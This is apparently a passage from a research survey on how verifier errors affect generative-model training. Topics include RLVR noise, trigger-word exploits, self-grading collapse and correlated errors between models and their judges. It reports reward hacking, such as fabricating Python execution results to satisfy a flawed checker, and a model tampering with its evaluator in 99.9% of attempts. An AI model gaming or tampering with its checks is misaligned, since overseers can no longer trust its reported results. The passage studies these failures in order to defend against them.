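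The verifier may also change. Its centre can move towards the truth if it keeps learning from new human labels, but it can also drift towards whatever the generator produces. If the interval in the example moves halfway to the generator's new mean after each round, the outcome depends on where the generator starts. A generator that starts at 1.0 ends at 0.42, and one that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.17.

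*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies users whose tastes shift towards the images they see. Without real data, any type of image can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage. In the experiment, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats moved the generator towards cats. Tastes shifted by only 1% per round, so the results mostly show the effect of the initial preference.

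When 90% of each training set was real, the mix of types stayed nearly even whichever type users preferred at first. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data leads to a single outcome from any starting point, but their theorem doesn't explain this stability. With the settings in this experiment, the proof would require synthetic data to make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set.

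The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four types of image to keep at least an 8% share each. A mixture of real images weighted towards the types that needed protection met this target when it made up a third of the training data, while an even mixture missed it at half.

### From linear models to language models

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a single correct set of coefficients, and that natural language may have no single "true model". They also keep the standard deviation fixed, so their theory cannot capture a loss of variety. At the verifier's centre, the accepted outputs in the one-dimensional example have a variance of only 0.29, so a generator that learned its spread from them would narrow quickly.

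*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) keeps the linear model but draws the inputs at random and centres the verifier on the truth. Even then, stricter checking isn't always better, because it leaves fewer examples and, when the generator's outputs vary little, tends to keep inputs the generator already handles well. Some randomness in the outputs therefore helps. In the earlier example, a generator that always produced exactly 1.0 would pass the filter every time and learn nothing.

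Sheen and Zhou also find that how strict the filter should be depends on how much of the model the training updates. If part of the model stays frozen, as in many methods that fine-tune language models with less compute, errors in the frozen part affect which examples pass. Tightening the filter can then reduce the error at first but increase it later.

Retraining can also strengthen some of a language model's skills while weakening others, which a single distance from the truth can't capture. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own training questions, and a stronger model checked and corrected the answers. After training on the accumulated data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's skills, estimated from its results on school mathematics problems, improved in some topics it had already handled well,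 such as money and finance, and declined in some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Checking the answers doesn't correct a set of questions that concentrates on what the model already does well.

Their remedy is to generate questions that target the model's weak skills and keep those to which the model gives conflicting plausible answers. With Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, while a standard method for self-generated questions reached 71.5%. The average rose with both methods, so a developer who tracked only the average could miss a skill that was getting worse.

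## What happens when a generator is trained to win a discriminator's approval?

Reinforcement learning updates the generator after every small batch of outputs, whereas retraining on accepted outputs updates it only once per round. The generator can therefore learn to exploit a flaw in the discriminator within a few hundred steps. For reasoning tasks, the discriminator is usually a verifier that returns 1 or 0, and researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies up to September 2026 and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can learn to trigger the errors.

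### Beating the group's average

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and has the verifier score each one. It then computes an advantage for each answer, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the accepted ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that question. A generator whose answers are all accepted therefore stops learning, whether or not they are right.

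### The signal factor J

Let f again be the wrong acceptance rate and g the wrong rejection rate. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − g and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is the signal that training can use:

$$J = 1 - f - g$$

If a share b of the answers is wrong, the group's average reward is 1 − g − Jb. Correct answers average Jb above this, and wrong answers average J(1 − b) below it. If f = 0.1 and g = 0.3, J is 0.6, so these gaps are 60% as large as with a perfect verifier. Swapping the two error rates leaves J unchanged.

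Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how the share of wrong answers to a question changes during training:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. When J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the share does not change systematically. When J is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training drives accuracy to zero.

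As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that the verifier's errors change how fast the generator learns but not the final result. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the delay is worse near the end of training. Getting down to 0.1% wrong answers then takes about ten times as long as getting down to 1%, compared with about three times if the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

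The generator must also sometimes produce a correct answer, because the equation gives no change when b = 1. Even when J is positive, the theory predicts that if there are several correct ways to solve a problem, the one the generator favoured at the start will crowd out the rest.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family as it learned to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the final scores matched the prediction less closely. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Longer training might have closed the gap to the clean run, but real training budgets are also limited.

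### Random flips

Some models still learn well from a verifier whose verdicts flip 40% of the time, which has a J of only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which training with clean rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 4.8% to 75.9%. When the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, the score still reached 72.0%. Training pushed the model towards wrong answers on those questions but towards correct ones on the other 60%, and much of what the model learns about solving problems carries over between questions.

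Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same study. J was 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on what the models had learned beforehand. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, with up to 90% of the labels corrupted. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests it was memorising them. Its test performance declined once half were wrong. Qwen did no better on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

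The architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama base model on more mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model could then learn under noisy rewards, which it had previously failed to do. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone didn't have this effect.

The harm from random error also depends on how the errors are distributed and how training is set up. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual answers led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third study, which used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, random flips led to losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, so a finding such as "robust to 40% noise" applies to the particular model and subject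 tested.

### Labels copied from the model's own mistakes

Wrong answer keys do more damage when they contain mistakes that the generator tends to make. In earlier work that seemed to show the opposite, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and it scored within 5% of the same model trained on correct answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, while other answers were in a format the checking program didn't recognise. Zhu and Kang used stronger models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

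When they repeated the training, the model trained on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The average drop grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

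The verifier rejects every correct answer to these questions, so g = 1 and J = −f, which is negative. The theory predicts that accuracy will fall towards zero, but the trained model still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt. The comparison with the box-only reward suggests that this was because the model was learning to present its answers properly, which helps on any question. With several attempts per question, however, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one.

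Labels made of random numbers had a different effect, because they almost never match anything the model writes and so leave little to reinforce. Zhu and Kang stopped these runs early because performance was collapsing, and the model ended up well below its starting point. With labels taken from the model's own errors, the average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. The model was being rewarded for answers it already tended to give, so high reward early in training can be a bad sign.

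Human errors in training data cause similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors the generator can learn to produce

The worst outcomes come from wrong answers that the generator can get the discriminator to accept. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one deliberate flaw to the checker and trained two models against it. The table gives the models' true accuracy on new sums after training. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B, a model from a different family.

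| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
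| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The "python" flaw ruined both models because they learned to write a snippet of Python, continue as if they had run it, and give a made-up result, rather than just add the word to a normal solution. With "Certainly", they learned to open with that word and then do the arithmetic much as before. The verifier soon accepted every answer, so the models stopped improving, but training didn't push them to get worse at arithmetic.

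This problem does not show up in J. Suppose 5% of the answers contain the trigger word and all of those are wrong, while 20% of the remaining answers are correct. The verifier accepts every correct answer and only 6% of wrong ones, so J is 0.94, which is nearly perfect. Because this verifier accepts every correct answer, its J can never be negative.

J compares right answers with wrong ones. A generator can't produce right answers at will, but it can change how it answers. Doing the arithmetic earns a reward 20% of the time, while writing the trigger word always earns one.

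Two things decide whether a trigger takes over: how often the generator uses it at the start, and whether the answers that contain it are better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues measure the second by the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers containing it when an exact verifier scores them. They trained OLMo3-7B separately on dozens of three-word triggers, each of which appeared in 5–15% of its answers before training. These four are typical:

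| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers that occur with good answers spread along with them, even if they start out rare, and accuracy stalls. Triggers that occur with bad answers lead to collapse if they are common. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare triggers of this kind tend to die out, probably because a trigger's advantage shrinks as the model improves. When ordinary answers are right 20% of the time, the trigger gets 0.8 more reward than they do on average, but only 0.1 more once they are right 90% of the time.

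A trigger does no harm if the generator never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier were perfect. A less reliable trigger also does less harm. When the verifier accepted the "python" answers only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy didn't stay at zero, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the flaw.

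A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a less accurate model. One version of the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses on one side only, which halved the range of wrong answers that passed. The models trained with this version were less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because training pushed their answers consistently in one direction.

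Wrong rejections that follow a pattern are usually less harmful, because the generator can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, J started near zero, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the task, though later than usual. The generator cannot avoid the rejections if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

These results held across three repetitions and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they come from one arithmetic task with flaws that the researchers planted. Real verifiers may have several interacting flaws.

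### Verifiers nobody sabotaged

Ordinary judges also have exploitable flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that some accept answers with no content, and that larger judges aren't reliably safer. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the generator's outputs became the same contentless phrase. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to contentless outputs that took over within about 170 steps.

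Reward models that score solutions step by step have failed in a similar way. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against one that was used to score whole solutions reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. Another reward model had withstood deliberate attacks before the generator was trained against it, but the generator still learned to exploit it.

Faulty unit tests did much less damage in one careful comparison. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. Presumably the wrong programs that passed had no common feature that the generator could learn to reproduce. Unit tests are riskier when the generator can edit them. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, came to tamper with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

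A model can also learn to cheat from the examples it trains on before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six models started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

A GAN's discriminator, unlike the fixed classifier in Ferbach and colleagues' retraining experiment, keeps training on the generator's latest images, so it can correct a growing imbalance between types of image. If one type grows to 30% of the generator's output but makes up only 0.1% of real images, the best possible discriminator gives it a score of about 0.003, and the generator has to stop overproducing it. A fixed reward model would keep giving those images a high score.

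### Models that grade themselves

Developers who have no answer key sometimes compute the reward from the model's own outputs. In the simplest version, the model answers a question several times, and each answer that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1. Other versions reward answers in which the model is confident.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that these methods strengthen whatever the model already prefers. With a KL penalty of weight τ, one round of majority voting can multiply the odds of the majority answer by at most e^(1/τ). If τ is 1 and the majority answer starts at 40%, its share can rise to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three, whether or not the answer is correct.

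The rewards can still be quite accurate at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct. If eight answers to a question are all wrong and three of them agree, those three get an undeserved reward, but the other five correctly get nothing.

That accuracy doesn't last. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting, it at first did as well as a model trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, much as in the overoptimisation curves. They varied the main training settings and combined the most stable ones, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

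Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led the model to write very short answers, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding the average certainty per word led it to repeat itself, because repeated words are easy to predict.

When trained on 128 problems or fewer, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it learned to game the reward. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it reasons in general. They found that training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as training on 32. Both distances were small, so this is only modest support for their explanation. Self-grading may therefore be more useful for adapting a model to a small set of problems than for large-scale training.

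Average accuracy can hide the damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, self-grading caused models to lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it for only 0.7%, measured across three models, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. A model can score as well as before if it becomes very consistent on problems it usually gets right, even though it no longer solves some that it used to solve occasionally.

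A small amount of outside checking can help a great deal. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer counted only if the proof checker Lean confirmed it, and three models then did almost as well as with correct labels (35.40 against 35.56 for one of them, averaged over nine benchmarks). In another experiment, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

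Even a poor outside verifier can be useful if its verdicts aren't final. One tool was right in only 25–39% of its approvals, but giving extra weight to the votes it approved beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer it rejected made results worse.

A model can also check its own work instead of counting votes, which is safer when checking is much easier than solving. This was tested by He and colleagues on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, which is easier to check than most tasks. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it started to exploit its own checking, but they then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's success rate rose from about 60% to over 80%. The untuned model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check.

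### The dispute over random rewards

He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly every majority answer was wrong, and it still improved on other mathematics tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero and contain no information about which answers are right.

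Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the model. They argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in the form of code, which is useful.

Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model was finished.

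A third group calculated that clipping has too little effect to explain the gain. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and suggest that the strength of the model explains them instead. The three groups used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so their results don't settle what causes the gain. Memorization of the test explains the difference between old and new benchmarks well, but not gains in models that hadn't seen the test. Zhu and Kang's result with the box-only reward suggests that part of any such gain may simply come from learning the expected format.

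The dispute matters beyond random rewards because much of the research uses the same models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a generator, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. A remedy that seems to work with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 may only have brought out what the model had already learned. Comparing the remedy with random or box-only rewards would reveal this, as would testing it on a second model family and on a benchmark newer than the model.

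### Remedies and their costs

If the error rates are known, the reward can be corrected with arithmetic. A verifier's average reward is f for a wrong answer and f + J for a correct one, so the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

With f = 0.1 and g = 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction makes rewards more variable, and they become extreme as J approaches zero. It has to come after the comparison within the group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

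Cai and colleagues proposed this correction along with a simpler one that needs only the rate of wrong rejections. A system can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second, small verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the simpler correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the verifier reject certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real verifier. Neither correction has been tested in training against an exploitable error. On labels taken from the model's own mistakes, the simpler correction failed even with the true error rates, because the chance of an error in those labels depends on the question.

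Better verifiers also help less than their accuracy suggests. One system uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%, but no figure was reported for how many wrong answers the model accepts. Another verifier was far more accurate than the standard one on a fixed test but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

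Researchers can defend a judge against contentless answers by fine-tuning it on the ones that fooled it. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But newly found triggers still fooled the fine-tuned judges between 9% and 31% of the time, and the experiment used only one pairing of generator and judge.

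Auditing answer keys, tests and graders corrects errors at their source. For wrong answer keys, rechecking the labels is the only remedy in the survey that worked. For faulty tests, researchers sampled 16 programs per problem to find tests that wrong programs would pass, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong acceptances. Closing loopholes in the graders of tool-using agents reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering the agents' success rate. Audits can only fix errors in the parts that are checked, and each new environment needs its own audit.

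In a more experimental approach, researchers identified a pattern in the activations of the generator, Phi-4-mini, that accompanies shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it strongly. Tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's internals and has been tried on only one kind of cheating.

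Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to make progress slower instead of letting it plateau. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" took an exact check on every second step, which is expensive if a human expert has to do the checking.

In most cases the trigger remained. The model learned to include it in properly reasoned answers, so the flawed verifier accepted everything and no longer influenced training. The model then learned only from the exact checks. If training later went back to the flawed verifier alone, the verifier would provide almost no signal.

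Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that test a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Even a small sample would catch the worst failures. For example, by the end of the "python" run, a sample of 20 accepted answers would most likely have included no correct ones.

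## How often does a checker miss errors because it shares them?

A checker helps only when the generator is wrong, so its value depends on how likely it is to catch the generator's errors. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because it mostly covers answers the generator got right.

Suppose a generator gets 10% of questions wrong and a checker misjudges 10% of the generator's answers. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. When both error rates equal p, the chance that both systems err on the same question is

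$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If the generator and checker each err on 10% of items and their errors are unrelated, both err on 1% of items, so the checker misses a tenth of the generator's errors. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, both err on 0.01 + 0.036, or 4.6%, of items, and the checker misses 46% of the generator's errors.

Out of 1,000 answers, the checker with r = 0.4 misjudges 54 of the 900 right ones and 46 of the 100 wrong ones, so it is right 90% of the time. But 5.2% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 1.2% if the errors were unrelated.

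Dividing the formula by p gives the share of the generator's errors that the checker misses, p + r(1 − p). If both systems improved until each erred on only 1% of questions, but the correlation stayed at 0.4, the checker would still miss 41% of the generator's remaining errors.

These figures are for a checker that gives a yes-or-no verdict. A checker that answers the question itself and compares the two answers misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, this checker misses 28% of the generator's errors instead of 46%.

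### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. With two versions, the system can switch to a safe state when they disagree. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the results differed. If both programs make the same mistake, comparing their results won't reveal it.

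*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and counted a failure whenever a program's output differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

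Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed.

The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

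A little probability theory, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, shows why working separately isn't enough. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate expected if programs failed independently, and the second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 20% of inputs are hard, every program has a 50% chance of failing on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 10% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 5%, five times the 1% expected under independence.

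Different methods can make different inputs hard. If the second team's method had trouble with a different fifth of the inputs, the two programs would never fail together, whereas independent failures would sometimes coincide. Littlewood and Miller used similar reasoning to argue that deliberately varying the methods might make multi-version systems more dependable.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say it tested one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Evidence against independence doesn't show that voting is useless.

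Correlated failures make very high reliability difficult to prove. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion. A correlation of only 0.001 would make joint failures about a hundred times as common, and detecting that would take an enormous number of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical software needs.

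### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

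Out of a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using another language or agent often didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common cause was a geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle containing the points.

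Ron and colleagues also simulated majority votes with every possible set of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and they consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The gain from voting looks smaller when the shared mistake is considered separately. The reported counts are consistent with a cluster of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. A randomly picked program has a 37.5% chance of belonging to this cluster. Three randomly picked programs have a 31% chance of including at least two of its members, in which case the vote also fails on those inputs. Most of the drop in average failures came from outvoting a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs.

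Adding more programs to the vote would help correct this mistake, since fewer than half of them make it. If more than half did, adding programs would make a wrong majority more likely.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve models wrote in five programming languages for 224 contest problems. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests. In 66% of program pairs, the two programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, this was true of 72% of pairs.

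Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24–27% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the change was to request an unconventional solution.

The chance baseline assumes every test is equally difficult, so hard tests account for some of the excess over chance. This hardly matters to someone relying on the vote, because a test that is hard for every program still produces a wrong majority.

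Test results can also make programs look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, though most of these came from the same mistake. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size.

### Do language models choose the same wrong answers?

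The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 from another. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
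|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard, four options | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. But on the HuggingFace leaderboard each factor added only about 7 percentage points, so unrelated models showed most of the same agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size.

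Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. If every model independently picked the most tempting wrong option 75% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two wrong options, pairs would agree 59% of the time. The Helm average could therefore arise without anything special in the models' training. Some individual pairs suggest a closer connection, however. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

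Whatever the cause, the agreement distorts evaluation. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

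$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models agree on 75% of questions, κ is 0.28. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

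Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge resembles good models and should score them higher. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

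In one case, a larger Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But in code, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures had less in common with other models' failures. They suggest that weak models share simple errors that stronger ones avoid. The trend may therefore depend on the task.

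### Do models accept their own errors more readily?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure from scores alone, because the judge's outputs may be better than other models', or the judge may rate all outputs too highly. A cleaner test uses answers known to be wrong and compares how often each model accepts its own errors with how often it accepts other models' errors.

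Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran this test on questions about medical images, using five datasets and six small open-weight models that read both images and text. In the first experiment, each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Wrong acceptances were more common than wrong rejections in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

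Next, each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for some judges accepting more answers in general and some models' errors being more convincing to every judge. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that would accept 60% of comparable errors by others would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

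When the models solved the same questions again with their earlier answers hidden, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A model that misreads a scan while answering tends to misread it again while checking, so a preference for a familiar style is probably not the main reason it misses the error.

The researchers also replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right answers they had accepted before. Their verdicts depended partly on the image, but not in a way that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

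When the models used such verdicts as feedback over five rounds of answering and checking, they corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers. Between 67% and 96% of those answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted.

These rates are probably close to the worst case. The models were small, and Jin and colleagues found that checkers accepted wrong answers 22–34 percentage points less often on general image questions. Checking is also no easier than answering when both depend on seeing the same detail, whereas someone checking an equation can substitute the solution back in.

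### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Adding judges from different companies is a common way to reduce such errors. The effective number of checkers shows how much the extra judges contribute. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance v, and every pair of judges has error correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

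$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

However many judges the panel has, this number can't exceed 1/r.

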